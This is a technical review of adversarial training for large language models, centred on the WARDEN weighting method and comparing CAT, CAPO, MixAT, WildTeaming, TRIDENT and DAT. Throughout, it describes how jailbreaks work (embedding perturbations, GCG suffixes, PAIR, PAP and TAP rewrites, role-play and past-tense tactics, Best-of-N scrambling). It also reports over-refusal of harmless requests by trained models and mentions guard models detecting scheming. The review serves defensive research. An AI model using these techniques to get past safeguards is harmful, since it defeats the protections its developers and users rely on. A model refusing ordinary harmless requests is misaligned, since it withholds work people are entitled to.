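Most adversarial training, including AdvGRPO, gives every attack the same weight. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) introduces WARDEN, which gives the hardest attacks more weight. WARDEN changes only the weights and takes its attacks from three earlier methods, CAT, CAPO and MixAT, which alter the vectors that represent a prompt instead of searching for new words. It lowered attack success rates in most tests, but the largest gains came on models that the earlier methods had left poorly defended, and some models trained with it refused many harmless requests.

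### Attacking vectors instead of words

A language model turns each token of a prompt into a vector, called its embedding. A search among tokens has to test many separate substitutions, but vectors can change gradually, so an attacker with access to the model can calculate which small change most increases the probability of a harmful response. If $E(x)$ is the sequence of embeddings for a harmful request $x$, and $y$ is the harmful response, the attack looks for

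$$\delta^{*}=\arg\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le r}\log p_\theta(y\mid E(x)+\delta)$$

where $r$ limits how far each token's vector can move. The altered vectors usually match no real text.

In 2024, Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues, in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, built two training methods on this attack. The first, continuous adversarial training (CAT), gives each harmful request the loss

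$$L=\log p_\theta(y\mid E(x)+\delta^{*})-\log p_\theta(\tilde y\mid E(x)+\delta^{*})$$

where $\tilde y$ is a refusal. The loss is positive when the model under attack finds the harmful response more likely than the refusal. CAT also trains on ordinary conversations, seven for each harmful request, to keep the model useful. Each attack takes 20 forward and backward passes through the model, compared with 2,570 for R2D2, an earlier method that trains on suffixes found by GCG.

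On Mistral-7B, CAT reduced GCG's success rate from 87.5 to 17.5 per cent. The success rate of AutoDAN, which evolves jailbreaks with a genetic algorithm, fell from 65 per cent to zero. The training data contained neither kind of attack. But PAIR's rewritten requests still succeeded 77.5 per cent of the time, down from 90. The altered vectors seem to be responsible for the gains. When Xhonneux and colleagues fine-tuned two smaller models without them, GCG's success rate fell by only 2.5 points on one model and rose by 2.5 on the other.

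Fu and Wang propose a theory of why training on altered vectors protects against attacks written in real text. They analyse a simplified transformer that learns linear regression from examples in its prompt, and prove an upper bound on its error when an attacker changes some of those examples. The bound falls as the limit $r$ used in training rises. It also depends on the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how much the matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. Fu and Wang therefore add to CAT a penalty on the variance of these values. The proof does not cover language models, but they report a better balance of robustness and usefulness on six of them.

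Xhonneux and colleagues' second method, continuous adversarial preference optimisation (CAPO), needs no ordinary conversations. It compares the model with its original version, $p_0$:

$$h=\log\frac{p_\theta(\tilde y\mid E(x)+\delta^{*})}{p_0(\tilde y\mid x)}-\log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid E(x)+\delta^{*})}{p_0(y\mid x)}$$

This margin, $h$, measures how much more the model under attack favours the refusal than the original model did without an attack. Training minimises $(h-m)^2$, where $m=1/(2\beta)$ is the target margin. With $\beta=0.25$, the target is 2, so the odds of the refusal over the harmful response should be about 7.4 times what they were originally.

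The squared loss comes from identity preference optimisation (IPO), a method for training models on pairs of better and worse answers. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) explains that the square helps keep the model's preferences from moving too far from the original ones. In CAPO, this partly serves the same purpose as the ordinary conversations in CAT.

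Over-refusal was still a concern, because every harmful request in training was paired with the same refusal and most of the requests were commands. Xhonneux and colleagues noticed that the R2D2 model refused to tell a story when they commanded it to but agreed when they asked politely. To test for this, they wrote 40 harmless requests in the same commanding style, on subjects such as baking a cake. The R2D2 model answered 42.5 per cent of them, and CAT models answered between 65 and 100 per cent.

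### Adding paraphrases

The weakness against PAIR led Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025), in *MixAT*, to combine embedding perturbations with natural-language attacks. For about half of the training batches, their method rewrites a harmful request using one of 40 persuasion strategies, a technique called PAP, and then perturbs the embeddings of the rewritten request. For the rest, it perturbs the embeddings of the original request.

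The table gives success rates for GCG and PAIR, and then the share of requests for which at least one of seven kinds of attack succeeded. The last two columns show the share of harmless requests the models answered, first from the set of 40 and then from the 250 in XSTest. All figures are percentages.

| Target and training | GCG | PAIR | At least one attack | Harmless: set of 40 | Harmless: XSTest |
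|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, original | 85.0 | 97.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.8 |
| Zephyr-7B, CAT | 5.0 | 42.5 | 70.0 | 97.5 | 50.8 |
| Zephyr-7B, MixAT | 12.5 | 0.0 | 15.0 | 97.5 | 74.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, original | 47.5 | 67.5 | 90.0 | 100.0 | 98.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, CAT | 7.5 | 70.0 | 82.5 | 65.0 | 48.4 |
| Llama-3-8B, MixAT | 22.5 | 2.5 | 25.0 | 85.0 | 40.0 |

CAT gave Llama-3-8B no measurable protection against PAIR. MixAT blocked PAIR almost completely, even though the paraphrases it trained on came from a different method. Training on paraphrases alone, without altered vectors, was not enough. With Zephyr trained this way, GCG still succeeded 55 per cent of the time, and at least one attack succeeded on 77.5 per cent of requests.

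The two measures of over-refusal give very different results. CAT's version of Zephyr answered 39 of the 40 harmless requests, but only about half of those in XSTest. A model can therefore score high on the 40-request set and still refuse many harmless requests. Zhang and colleagues used only that set to test WARDEN for over-refusal.

### From the worst case to a set of weights

WARDEN applies distributionally robust optimisation to one batch at a time. Suppose a batch contains $n$ attacks with losses $L_1,\dots,L_n$. Ordinary training gives each a weight of $1/n$. In WARDEN, an imaginary opponent chooses weights $q$ that make the total loss as high as possible, and the model learns to reduce that total:

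$$\min_\theta\;\max_{q:\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\|u)\le\epsilon}\Big\{\sum_i q_iL_i-\kappa D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,u)\Big\}$$

Here $u$ is the equal weighting, and the opponent may choose any weighting in a KL ball of radius $\epsilon$. The $\kappa$ term further penalizes uneven weights, which keeps the calculation stable.

Since $u$ is uniform, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,u)=\log n-H(q)$, so limiting the divergence to $\epsilon$ keeps the entropy of the weights at or above $\log n-\epsilon$. The effective number of attacks in a batch, $e^{H(q)}$, is therefore at least $n e^{-\epsilon}$, which is about 90 per cent of the batch when $\epsilon$ is 0.1.

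To turn this problem into a formula that a computer can minimise, Zhang and colleagues replace the limit with a price $\lambda$ on divergence. For a given model, the worst case equals

$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\Big\{\lambda\epsilon+\max_q\Big[\sum_i q_iL_i-(\lambda+\kappa)D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,u)\Big]\Big\}$$

The two versions have the same value because the problem is concave in $q$ and equal weights are strictly inside the ball. The part in square brackets is the standard attacker objective, with losses instead of rewards and $\lambda+\kappa$ instead of $\beta$. Its solution has the same form as the optimal attacker $p^{*}$:

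$$q_i=\frac{e^{L_i/(\lambda+\kappa)}}{\sum_j e^{L_j/(\lambda+\kappa)}}$$

Substituting these weights gives the dual form of the problem, known as log-sum-exp:

$$\min_\theta\;\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\Big\{\lambda\epsilon+(\lambda+\kappa)\log\Big[\frac{1}{n}\sum_i e^{L_i/(\lambda+\kappa)}\Big]\Big\}$$

Each parameter update multiplies every attack's contribution by its weight $q_i$. This takes little extra computation and doesn't change the search for attacks.

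The sum $\lambda+\kappa$ acts as a temperature. The table uses a batch of four attacks with losses of 1, 1, 1 and 4. Its last column gives the second term of the dual form, without $\lambda\epsilon$.

| Temperature | Weight of the hard attack (%) | KL divergence from equal weights (nats) | Log-sum-exp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 25 | 0 | 1.75 |
| 10 | 31 | 0.01 | 1.84 |
| 3.24 | 46 | 0.10 | 2.05 |
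| 1 | 87 | 0.86 | 2.75 |
| Near 0 | 100 | 1.39 | 4.00 |

At a high temperature the result is the ordinary average, and near zero it is the largest loss in the batch.

Zhang and colleagues set $\lambda$ in two ways. The optimised version recalculates it for every batch. The derivative of the dual form with respect to $\lambda$ is $\epsilon-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,u)$, so the best $\lambda$ makes the divergence equal $\epsilon$. In the example, with $\epsilon$ and $\kappa$ both at 0.1, the best $\lambda$ is about 3.14. If the divergence is below $\epsilon$ even when $\lambda$ is zero, the method uses zero. The learned version starts from $\lambda=5$ and adjusts it by gradient descent during training.

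### A minus sign in the published loss

Zhang and colleagues, like the original CAPO paper, write CAPO's loss as $-(h-m)^2$ and minimise it. Taken literally, this would drive the margin $h$ away from its target. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) and *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) both give the IPO loss as a positive square. The minus sign belongs to a related method, direct preference optimisation, where it precedes a log-probability that training should increase.

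The mistake is probably only in the printed formula. An embedding attack lowers $h$, so most examples would start below the target, and the printed loss would push the model further towards harmful responses. But the trained models became more robust, which suggests that the code used the positive square.

In WARDEN, the wrong sign would also reverse the weights. Suppose the target margin is 2 and two attacks have margins of 2 and −1. Their losses should be 0 and 9, so the second attack, which exposes a weakness in the model, should get more weight. The printed formula gives losses of 0 and −9, so the first attack would get more weight even though the model already handles it as intended.

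Even with the correct sign, the CAPO loss can be high for an attack that the model already refuses firmly. A margin of 5 also has a loss of 9, because it overshoots the target by 3. WARDEN could then put extra weight on that attack, and the update would weaken the refusal. The CAT and MixAT losses avoid this because they keep falling as the refusal becomes more likely.

### Lower success rates and more refusals

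Zhang and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B, Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. They tested the models on 40 HarmBench requests, using four types of attack: the plain request, jailbreaks written by people, AutoDAN and GCG. Each cell of the table gives the average attack success rate, followed by the share of the 40 harmless requests that the model answered, both in per cent. The researchers retrained the equal-weight models themselves.

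| Target and base method | Equal weights | WARDEN, learned λ | WARDEN, optimised λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, CAPO | 44.12; 97.5 | 38.63; 95 | 20.63; 95 |
| Zephyr-7B, CAPO | 22.62; 97.5 | 19.75; 55 | 12.13; 47.5 |
| Llama-2-7B, CAPO | 0; 85 | 0.25; 97.5 | 0.125; 97.5 |
| Mistral-7B, CAT | 10.00; 100 | 5.62; 95 | 5.75; 95 |
| Zephyr-7B, CAT | 7.50; 90 | 3.88; 100 | 6.25; 97.5 |
| Llama-2-7B, CAT | 10.63; 97.5 | 7.75; 97.5 | 6.50; 97.5 |
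| Llama-3-8B, CAT | 6.25; 100 | 0; 65 | 4.50; 100 |

The largest improvement was for CAPO on Mistral-7B, where the optimised version more than halved the average attack success rate. Plain harmful requests succeeded 13 times out of 40, down from 27. The choice of requests is unlikely to explain a difference that large. The model answered nearly as many harmless requests as before.

However, the equal-weight model was a weak starting point. When Xhonneux and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with CAPO, GCG succeeded 20 per cent of the time and AutoDAN never did, although the model answered only about 64 per cent of the harmless requests. In Zhang and colleagues' version, GCG succeeded 55 per cent of the time and AutoDAN 25 per cent. Part of the reason may be that the original paper has the placeholder "X" where the value of $\beta$ for Mistral should be, so anyone who repeats the training has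 to choose a value. A better $\beta$ might achieve some of what WARDEN did. Attacks also succeeded about half as often against CAT with equal weights as against the best CAPO model with WARDEN.

On Zephyr-7B, the optimised version answered only 19 of the 40 harmless requests, down from 39. A model that refuses half of simple requests will probably refuse more attacks too, so the lower attack success rate is weak evidence that the weighting helped. MMLU accuracy barely reflected the over-refusal, falling only from 58.2 to 56.5 per cent. The over-refusal may have arisen partly because CAPO does not train on ordinary conversations, which could counteract the extra weight on refusals. However, under the same method Mistral answered only slightly fewer harmless requests than before, and Llama-2 answered more.

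Llama-3-8B with CAT and a learned $\lambda$ resisted every attack in the test, but it answered only 65 per cent of the harmless requests. The optimised version still answered all of them, but attack success fell only from 6.25 to 4.50 per cent.

Small differences in the table mean little. One extra success out of 40 adds 2.5 percentage points to the rate for an attack type and about 0.6 points to the average of all four. Success rates also vary from run to run. When Dékány and colleagues ran PAIR three times against the same CAT model, it succeeded 42.5, 17.5 and 5.0 per cent of the time. GCG's results varied less in their study, but it succeeded at least 12.5 per cent of the time against their MixAT version of Zephyr. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, measured zero for a published MixAT version.

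WARDEN's improvement on that MixAT model, from an average attack success rate of 1.25 per cent to zero, is therefore too small to interpret. The CAT results are more persuasive together than separately, because both versions of WARDEN outperformed the retrained equal-weight model on all four targets. But the published CAT models of Zephyr and Llama-3, also trained with equal weights, had average attack success rates of 5 and 1.25 per cent, lower than those of the optimised version of WARDEN.

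### How strong the weighting should be

Zhang and colleagues varied $\epsilon$ and the treatment of $\lambda$ for CAPO on Mistral-7B. The average attack success rate was lowest at an $\epsilon$ of about 0.1 and rose at larger values, while the model's general usefulness hardly changed. They suggest stronger weighting concentrates training on too few attacks. An $\epsilon$ of 0.1 is fairly mild. In a batch of 64, the size Xhonneux and colleagues used for CAPO, it lets a single attack take at most about 10 per cent of the weight, compared with 1.6 per cent under equal weighting.

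How $\lambda$ was set seemed to matter more. The average success rate was 53.6 per cent with $\lambda$ fixed at 5, 36.9 per cent when $\lambda$ started at 5 and then adapted, and 20.6 per cent when the method recalculated $\lambda$ for each batch. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the strength of the weighting has to adapt during training.

This conclusion is hard to reconcile with the result for equal weights, which correspond to an infinite $\lambda$. The optimised $\lambda$ quickly fell to low values, so a fixed value of 5 lies between the two and should give a success rate between 44.1 and 20.6 per cent, but it did worse than both.

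The learned $\lambda$ could not have moved far either. Its gradient is $\epsilon$ minus the divergence, and in a batch of 64 the divergence cannot exceed $\log 64$, or about 4.2. At a learning rate of 0.001, the 360 updates in the original CAPO training could lower $\lambda$ by no more than about 1.5. For CAT on Llama-3-8B, the learning rate was 100 times smaller, so $\lambda$ would have stayed within a few hundredths of 5, even though that model's attack success rate fell to zero.

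Adaptation is therefore unlikely to explain all of the gap between a fixed and a learned $\lambda$. Zhang and colleagues report only one result for each setting, so some of the gap may be chance variation between training runs. Repeating the training with several random seeds would show how much of WARDEN's advantage is reliable.

### A divergence between weightings, not between prompts

"Information-theoretic" has a narrower meaning here than in the work on diverse attackers. WARDEN measures the KL divergence between two weightings of the same attacks, not how much the attacks differ from one another. If a batch has nine prompts from family A and one from family B, all with the same loss, WARDEN weights each prompt equally. Family A then keeps 90 per cent of the total weight, and family B gains weight only if its loss is higher than family A's.

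If family B is missing from the data, the weighting cannot add it. The divergence from $u$ is infinite for any distribution that includes an attack outside the batch, so a very large $\epsilon$ would not bring in new ones. The perturbations change during training, but they start from the requests and paraphrases that the base method supplies. A GFlowNet attacker, by contrast, changes which prompts are available to train on. The two approaches could work together, with the GFlowNet attacker finding varied attacks and the weighting emphasizing those that still succeed.

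Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that giving more weight to hard attacks in the training data does not guarantee robustness to substantially different unseen attacks. Their four attack types leave out those that CAT handles worst. In their tests, attacks on the published CAT version of Zephyr had an average success rate of only 5 per cent. When Dékány and colleagues attacked a published CAT version of Zephyr with 240 HarmBench requests, PAIR succeeded on 20.8 per cent of them. PAP succeeded on 38.3 per cent, as did TAP, which searches through a tree of rewritten prompts.

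## Tests against jailbreaks the model was not trained on (2024–2026)

Training on altered vectors left CAT models vulnerable to PAIR, PAP and TAP, which all rewrite requests in ordinary language. One possible remedy is to train on a wider range of attacks. A proper test of this would vary only the range of training attacks, then test the model on a different kind of attack. Few studies come close to this. In those that do, variety helps most against attacks that resemble the training set, and some of the apparent benefit comes from using stronger attacks. Other studies found that broader training data made little difference, or helped only in some cases.

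### Degrees of novelty

A "novel" jailbreak can be anything from a new prompt by a familiar attacker to an attack aimed at one particular defence. The table lists the tests from weakest to strongest and shows where the earlier experiments fit.

| What is new in the test | Experiments that tested a defence this way |
|---|---|
| New prompts from the attacker used in training | GFlowNet, Stable-GFlowNet, Active Attacks |
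| Another attacker of the same kind | GFlowNet, Stable-GFlowNet, Active Attacks |
| An unseen family of attacks | DiveR-CT, Stable-GFlowNet (Jailbreak-R1), self-play, AdvGRPO, IBProtector, CAT, MixAT, WARDEN |
| An attack published after training | None by design |
| An attacker that adapts to the defended model | Self-play, IBProtector, CAT, MixAT, WARDEN |

The order is approximate. GCG and PAIR count as adaptive here because they search against the defended model, but neither uses knowledge of how the defence works. The boundary between attack families is also a matter of judgement. TAP, for example, works much like PAIR, so a model trained on PAIR prompts is partly prepared for it.

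Even a test on an unseen family of jailbreaks does not show that diversity in the training prompts caused an improvement. Suppose a developer has 1,000 training prompts from family A and wants to know whether training on family B as well would help against family C. Adding 1,000 prompts from B would double the training set, so a fair comparison would use 500 from each family instead. The prompts from B should also succeed about as often as those from A. A model learns little from attacks it already refuses, so if B's prompts succeed more often, their strength could explain the gain.

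### WildTeaming

*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) gets varied attacks by reusing chatbot users' tactics instead of adding an entropy term. A team led from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI collected 16,854 harmful prompts that users had written, then had GPT-4 list the jailbreak tactics in each. The tactics fell into 5,688 clusters, such as opening with a content warning or disguising harm as humour. To produce a new attack, a language model rewrites a plain harmful request using several randomly chosen tactics.

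The researchers measured the variety of attacks by counting the different prompts that worked. Each attack method gets 30 tries per request, and its score is the average of its success rates at finding at least one, two, three, four and five different working prompts. A method that always finds exactly one therefore scores 20 out of 100. Against Vicuna-7B, AutoDAN scored 19.4, PAIR 59.5 and WildTeaming 88.1, although all three found at least one working prompt for about nine requests in ten.

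The team then built WildJailbreak, a collection of 262,000 prompts and responses of four kinds: plain harmful requests, jailbreaks made from them, plain harmless requests, and harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks. The researchers fine-tuned a Llama 2 base model with seven billion parameters on 200,000 examples from WildJailbreak and 300,000 ordinary instructions with refusals removed. They also trained versions on only some of WildJailbreak's components. The table shows the results in per cent, with the DAN prompts as the outside test.

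| Safety data added | DAN attack success | WildJailbreak attack success | Refusals of harmless jailbreak-style requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0 | 71.0 | 0.8 |
| Earlier public safety data | 27.3 | 67.7 | 0.4 |
| All four components | 14.0 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Plain requests, harmful and harmless | 43.7 | 57.5 | 1.2 |
| Jailbreak-style requests, harmful and harmless | 16.0 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| Jailbreaks only | 44.3 | 1.0 | 54.8 |

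Training on plain requests helped only modestly against jailbreaks. Training on jailbreaks alone blocked nearly all of WildJailbreak's own attacks, but DAN prompts still succeeded 44.3 per cent of the time. Adding harmless requests that imitated the style of the training jailbreaks reduced this to 16.0 per cent. A model trained only on jailbreaks can learn to refuse anything that looks like its training prompts, which would explain why it refused more than half of the harmless imitations. When the training data includes these imitations, the model can't rely on style and has to respond to the request itself. What it learns may then carry over to jailbreaks in a different style.

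These training sets also differ in size. WildJailbreak contains only 50,050 plain harmful requests, so a training set limited to them could not reach the full mixture's 200,000 examples without repeating some. The larger number of examples may account for part of the improvement on DAN.

The team also varied the amount of safety data. As few as 2,000 examples made the model much safer, but it took up to 60,000, mixed with 150,000 ordinary examples, to raise the rate of satisfactory responses above 95 per cent across harmful and harmless requests. The 5,688 clusters of tactics allow about 16 million pairs, so each added jailbreak also tends to bring a new combination, and the experiment increases volume and variety together. No comparison in the study changes only the range of tactics while keeping the number and strength of the examples fixed.

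The DAN test is probably less independent of WildJailbreak than it looks. People shared DAN prompts online, and some of the chatbot users whose prompts supplied WildJailbreak's tactics may have copied them. But the earlier public safety data also included examples from the DAN collection, and the model trained on that data still did worse on DAN than the model trained on WildJailbreak. Overlap with the test probably doesn't fully explain the difference.

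WildJailbreak could also compensate for an attacker that keeps returning to fictional scenarios. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest adding outside jailbreaks in varied styles to AdvGRPO's training, which would address its weakness on DAN prompts.

### The same requests with one tactic or six

*TRIDENT* (Wu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compares training sets that contain the same underlying requests but use different numbers of jailbreak tactics. One set puts every request in the past tense. Another uses ReNeLLM, which combines paraphrasing, misspelling and changes of structure. The mixed set draws on both, as well as on ciphers, code, translation into less common languages and role play. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B on each set, with safe responses to the prompts.

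The table shows attack success rates as percentages. A response counts as a success only if GPT-4o mini gives it the highest harm score. The test sets are XSTest rewritten in the past tense, AdvBench rewritten as role play, and two collections of jailbreaks, DAN and JailbreakV.

| Training attacks | Past tense | Role play | DAN | JailbreakV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41 | 44 | 49 | 45 |
| Past tense only | 12 | 49 | 30 | 28 |
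| ReNeLLM only | 20 | 36 | 26 | 24 |
| Mix of six methods | 3 | 9 | 20 | 19 |

Training on past-tense rewrites gave no protection against role play, while training on the mixed set reduced the success rate of role-play attacks to 9 per cent. But the mixed set contained role play, so that result shows the value of including a family of attacks in training and doesn't show generalisation to a new one. DAN and JailbreakV are better tests of generalisation, and on those the mixed set led ReNeLLM by only five or six percentage points.

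In the past-tense column, the mixed set protected the model better than the specialised set did, even though it contained fewer past-tense rewrites. A likely reason is that its attacks were stronger. Wu and colleagues kept a rewrite for the mixed set only if it got past Llama-3.1-8B, and they describe no such filter for the single-tactic sets.

Their attack results support this explanation. Against Llama-3.0-8B, the six methods individually succeeded between 27 and 42 per cent of the time, and the mixed data 81 per cent. A random mixture would have had a success rate between those of its weakest and strongest components, so the difference must come largely from the filter. The fine-tuning comparison therefore used equal numbers of examples but almost certainly not equally strong attacks.

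Wu and colleagues also tested variety of wording, using training sets of 3,000 requests without jailbreak tactics. They made one low-variety set by rewriting requests in simpler vocabulary and another by choosing requests with high Self-BLEU. Averaged over seven test collections, the attack success rate was 27 per cent without training, 19 per cent with either low-variety set and 12 per cent with ordinary requests. Varied wording therefore seems to help in itself, though requests that share many words probably also share topics. The test collections consisted mainly of harmful requests without elaborate disguises, so the result provides little evidence about unseen jailbreak strategies.

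Similarly, models trained on only two of 14 kinds of harm did slightly better on those two than models trained on all 14, but worse on the other 12.

### Learning skills instead of individual attacks

Wu and colleagues suggest that their models resisted some unfamiliar tactics because jailbreak tactics resemble one another. *Adversarial Déjà Vu* (October 2025) has a similar central hypothesis, that new jailbreaks mostly recombine techniques from older ones. The researchers extracted these techniques, which they call adversarial skills, from 32 papers on attacks and reduced them to a smaller dictionary. They then trained models on varied combinations of skills. They report better robustness to unseen attacks and argue that the range of skills covered matters, not just the amount of data.

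If the hypothesis is right, a test on an unseen family can be easier than it appears, because the family may contain few unseen skills. Combinations of skills might then also be a better unit for diversity objectives. In the decomposition $H(X)=H(Z)+H(X\mid Z)$, $Z$ could stand for the combination of skills in a prompt, and an attacker could earn reward for combinations it has rarely used. Bullwinkel and colleagues propose a similar reward for strategies that differ from those in the attacker's recent output. As with strategy codes, rewarding new skill combinations would work only if researchers could check that the skills really differed.

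### Training on the distribution of harmful prompts

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, give two reasons why adversarial training fails. The search may miss the worst change to a training prompt, or the training prompts may leave out much of what people could write. Hu and colleagues argue that methods such as CAT address the first problem and neglect the second, and that this is why rewriting a request in the past tense can jailbreak a model when an optimised suffix does not.

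Their method, distributional adversarial training (DAT), starts from a harmful response $y$ and generates prompts $x$ that could have led to it. Most language models write from left to right, which makes this difficult. A diffusion language model can fill in missing text at any position, so it can take the response as given and fill in the prompt. By Bayes' rule, its ideal samples follow

$$p(x\mid y)=\frac{p(x)\,p(y\mid x)}{p(y)}$$

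This has the same form as $p^{*}$, the optimum of the attacker objective with a KL penalty, with $p(x)$ as the reference distribution, $\log p(y\mid x)$ as the reward and $\beta = 1$. If two prompts are equally likely under $p(x)$ and one is ten times as likely to produce the response, that prompt is ten times as likely to be sampled. In principle, the diffusion model therefore samples in proportion to a reward, as a GFlowNet does, without requiring a trained attacker.

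For each of 100 harmful responses, Hu and colleagues generated 1,000 prompts and kept the 16 that worked best against the target. This made the attacks stronger but somewhat less varied. They then applied CAT to the resulting 1,600 prompts, with a KL penalty to keep the target's behaviour on ordinary conversations close to the original.

They support the method with a bound. Let $\mathcal{R}_{\text{pop}}$ be the target's average loss under attack over the prompts that would naturally lead to harmful responses, and $\mathcal{R}_{\text{diff}}$ its average loss over prompts from the diffusion model. If the loss always lies between $-M$ and $M$, then

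$$|\mathcal{R}_{\text{pop}}-\mathcal{R}_{\text{diff}}|\le 2M\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the average total variation distance between the natural and generated prompts. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of prompts, so it runs from 0 to 1. At $\varepsilon=0.1$, the two averages can differ by at most a tenth of the full range of the loss. At $\varepsilon=1$, the bound allows any difference at all.

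Hu and colleagues assume a limit on $\varepsilon$ but do not measure it. The bound also applies to the diffusion model's whole distribution, whereas training used a small, filtered sample from it. Finally, the bound covers the average over natural prompts, but an adversary can choose an unnatural one.

### Where distributional training helped

The table gives results for Llama-3-8B, in per cent. The Best-of-N attack tries 1,000 randomly scrambled and recapitalised versions of each request. The Inpainting attack uses prompts from a diffusion model. The second-to-last column shows the share of requests for which at least one attack succeeded, and the last shows the share of XSTest's harmless requests that the model complied with.

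| Training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Inpainting | Any attack | XSTest compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39 | 30 | 99 | 98 | 100 | 66.0 |
| CAT | 4 | 13 | 0 | 88 | 88 | 46.4 |
| MixAT | 4 | 3 | 2 | 77 | 77 | 45.6 |
| Diffusion prompts without altered vectors | 20 | 13 | 88 | 23 | 88 | 53.6 |
| DAT | 8 | 8 | 0 | 32 | 36 | 46.4 |

DAT looks far more robust than the other defences when any successful attack counts as a failure, but nearly all of its advantage comes from its results against Inpainting, the method that generated its training prompts. Inpainting tested DAT only on new prompts from a familiar method, the weakest kind of novelty, while the other defences had never trained on this attack. On the other attacks in the table, DAT was about as robust as CAT. The pattern was the same on Qwen2.5-14B, where Inpainting succeeded 14 per cent of the time against DAT and 92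 per cent against CAT. XSTest compliance on that model was 46.4 per cent with DAT and 54.4 per cent with CAT.

The other rows provide a rare test against an attack published after the models were trained. Inpainting appeared in November 2025. Hu and colleagues tested it on a model trained with MixAT, a method published that May, and on released models from two 2024 methods, latent adversarial training and circuit breakers, which both work on a model's internal representations. GCG and PAIR succeeded at most 15 per cent of the time against these three models, but Inpainting succeeded between 77 and 94 per cent of the time, so robustness to earlier attacks gave little protection against the new one. MixAT, which trains on paraphrases as well as altered vectors, did best of the three, but the methods differ in too many ways to credit the variety of its training attacks alone.

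The row without altered vectors is more informative about diversity. The generated prompts were varied, with a mean cosine distance of about 0.82, although some of that may reflect differences of topic. Training on them cut the success rates of GCG and PAIR by about half but barely changed that of Best-of-N. Adding altered vectors cut the Best-of-N rate to zero. Varied natural prompts were therefore not enough to protect the model against random scrambling, and CAT provided that protection without them.

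### Separating variety from strength

Hu and colleagues ran two further comparisons that come closer to isolating variety. In one, they changed the number of different prompts per harmful response, and Inpainting's success rate fell from 54 per cent with one prompt to 22 per cent with 16. They say they matched the number of parameter updates across models, so models with fewer prompts presumably repeated them more often. Prompt strength is also unlikely to explain the drop, because if they kept the best prompts each time, the average strength would have fallen as the number of prompts rose.

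This is good evidence that variety helps, but only against more attacks from the same generator. The 22 per cent rate is lower than the 32 per cent in the main results, apparently because this version of the model refuses more (its XSTest compliance was around 40 per cent).

The other comparison kept the number of prompts at 16 and varied their strength. At equal levels of compliance, the model trained on the strongest prompts resisted 78 per cent of Inpainting attacks, while the model trained on the weakest, most of which failed as attacks, resisted 39 per cent. Training on a single strong prompt per response gave 46 per cent, which was still better than training on the 16 weakest. This fits the results of Lee and colleagues, whose first-stage GFlowNet set contained few working attacks and protected the target poorly.

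### Studies in which breadth helped little or not at all

*AttentionSwitch* (2026) describes a defence that selects and rescales a small number of a model's attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. The researchers trained the main version on plain harmful requests, jailbreaks written by people and GCG attacks, then trained a separate version on each type alone.

| Harmful training examples | Attacks rejected (%) | Over-refusal (%) |
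|---|---|---|
| All three types | 96.58 | 10.08 |
| Plain requests only | 96.44 | 10.32 |
| Jailbreaks written by people only | 98.32 | 11.12 |
| GCG attacks only | 97.18 | 11.44 |

The broadest training set had no advantage. Every version rejected more than 96 per cent of attacks, which leaves little room for differences, and the average includes the attack types that each version was trained on. The number of training examples may also have varied. But if breadth were essential, the version trained only on plain requests should have done noticeably worse.

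This seems to conflict with WildTeaming, where training on plain requests gave little protection against jailbreaks. The difference may come from the starting models. WildTeaming started with a base model, which had to learn refusal from the safety data. AttentionSwitch rescales existing attention heads, so it may mainly strengthen an ability to recognise harm that the model already has. Adjusting only a few heads would also make it harder for the model to memorise the style of a particular attack.

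Broader training data also gave inconsistent results for guard models, which are separate classifiers that monitor a language model for failures. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) compared a single guard trained on several additional kinds of failure with the combined detections of guards each trained on one. Neither approach trained on the kind of failure used in the test. The more varied training reliably improved detection of scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals, but had little or a negative effect on detection of some other failures. Guard models do not themselves refuse requests, so this is only indirect evidence about adversarial training.

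*Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025) teaches a model to draft an answer and check its safety before responding. Adding PAIR, PAP and GPTFuzz attacks to 63,000 examples from WildJailbreak improved resistance to TAP and ReNeLLM, neither of which was in the training data. But the added attacks also made the training set larger, so the improvement may be partly due to more data, and TAP is too close to PAIR to be a strong test of resistance to new attacks. In the same study, the method trained on 63,000 WildJailbreak examples resisted several attacks better than ordinary fine-tuning on all 262,000, so the form of the training responses can matter more than the quantity of data.

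Researchers can also vary the harmful responses instead of the prompts. *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) sampled harmful responses from a model and trained it to avoid them. This reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 75 per cent to 36 per cent with 64 independent samples, to 24 per cent with a sampling method designed to produce more varied responses, and to 41 per cent with a third method. The sampling budget was apparently the same, but the method designed for variety may also have found a larger number of harmful responses, or worse ones, so variety may not account for all of its advantage.

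Chance differences between training runs complicate all of these comparisons. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) studied 150 models from 75 base models. Pairs trained on the same data recipe had a correlation of 0.811 in their vulnerability to individual prompts, so a prompt that worked well on one did not always work well on the other. A measure of how well one model's worst prompts transfer to another averaged 0.931 for pairs with the same recipe and 0.918 for pairs with different recipes. Changing the recipe therefore changed which attacks worked only slightly more than retraining on the same recipe did.

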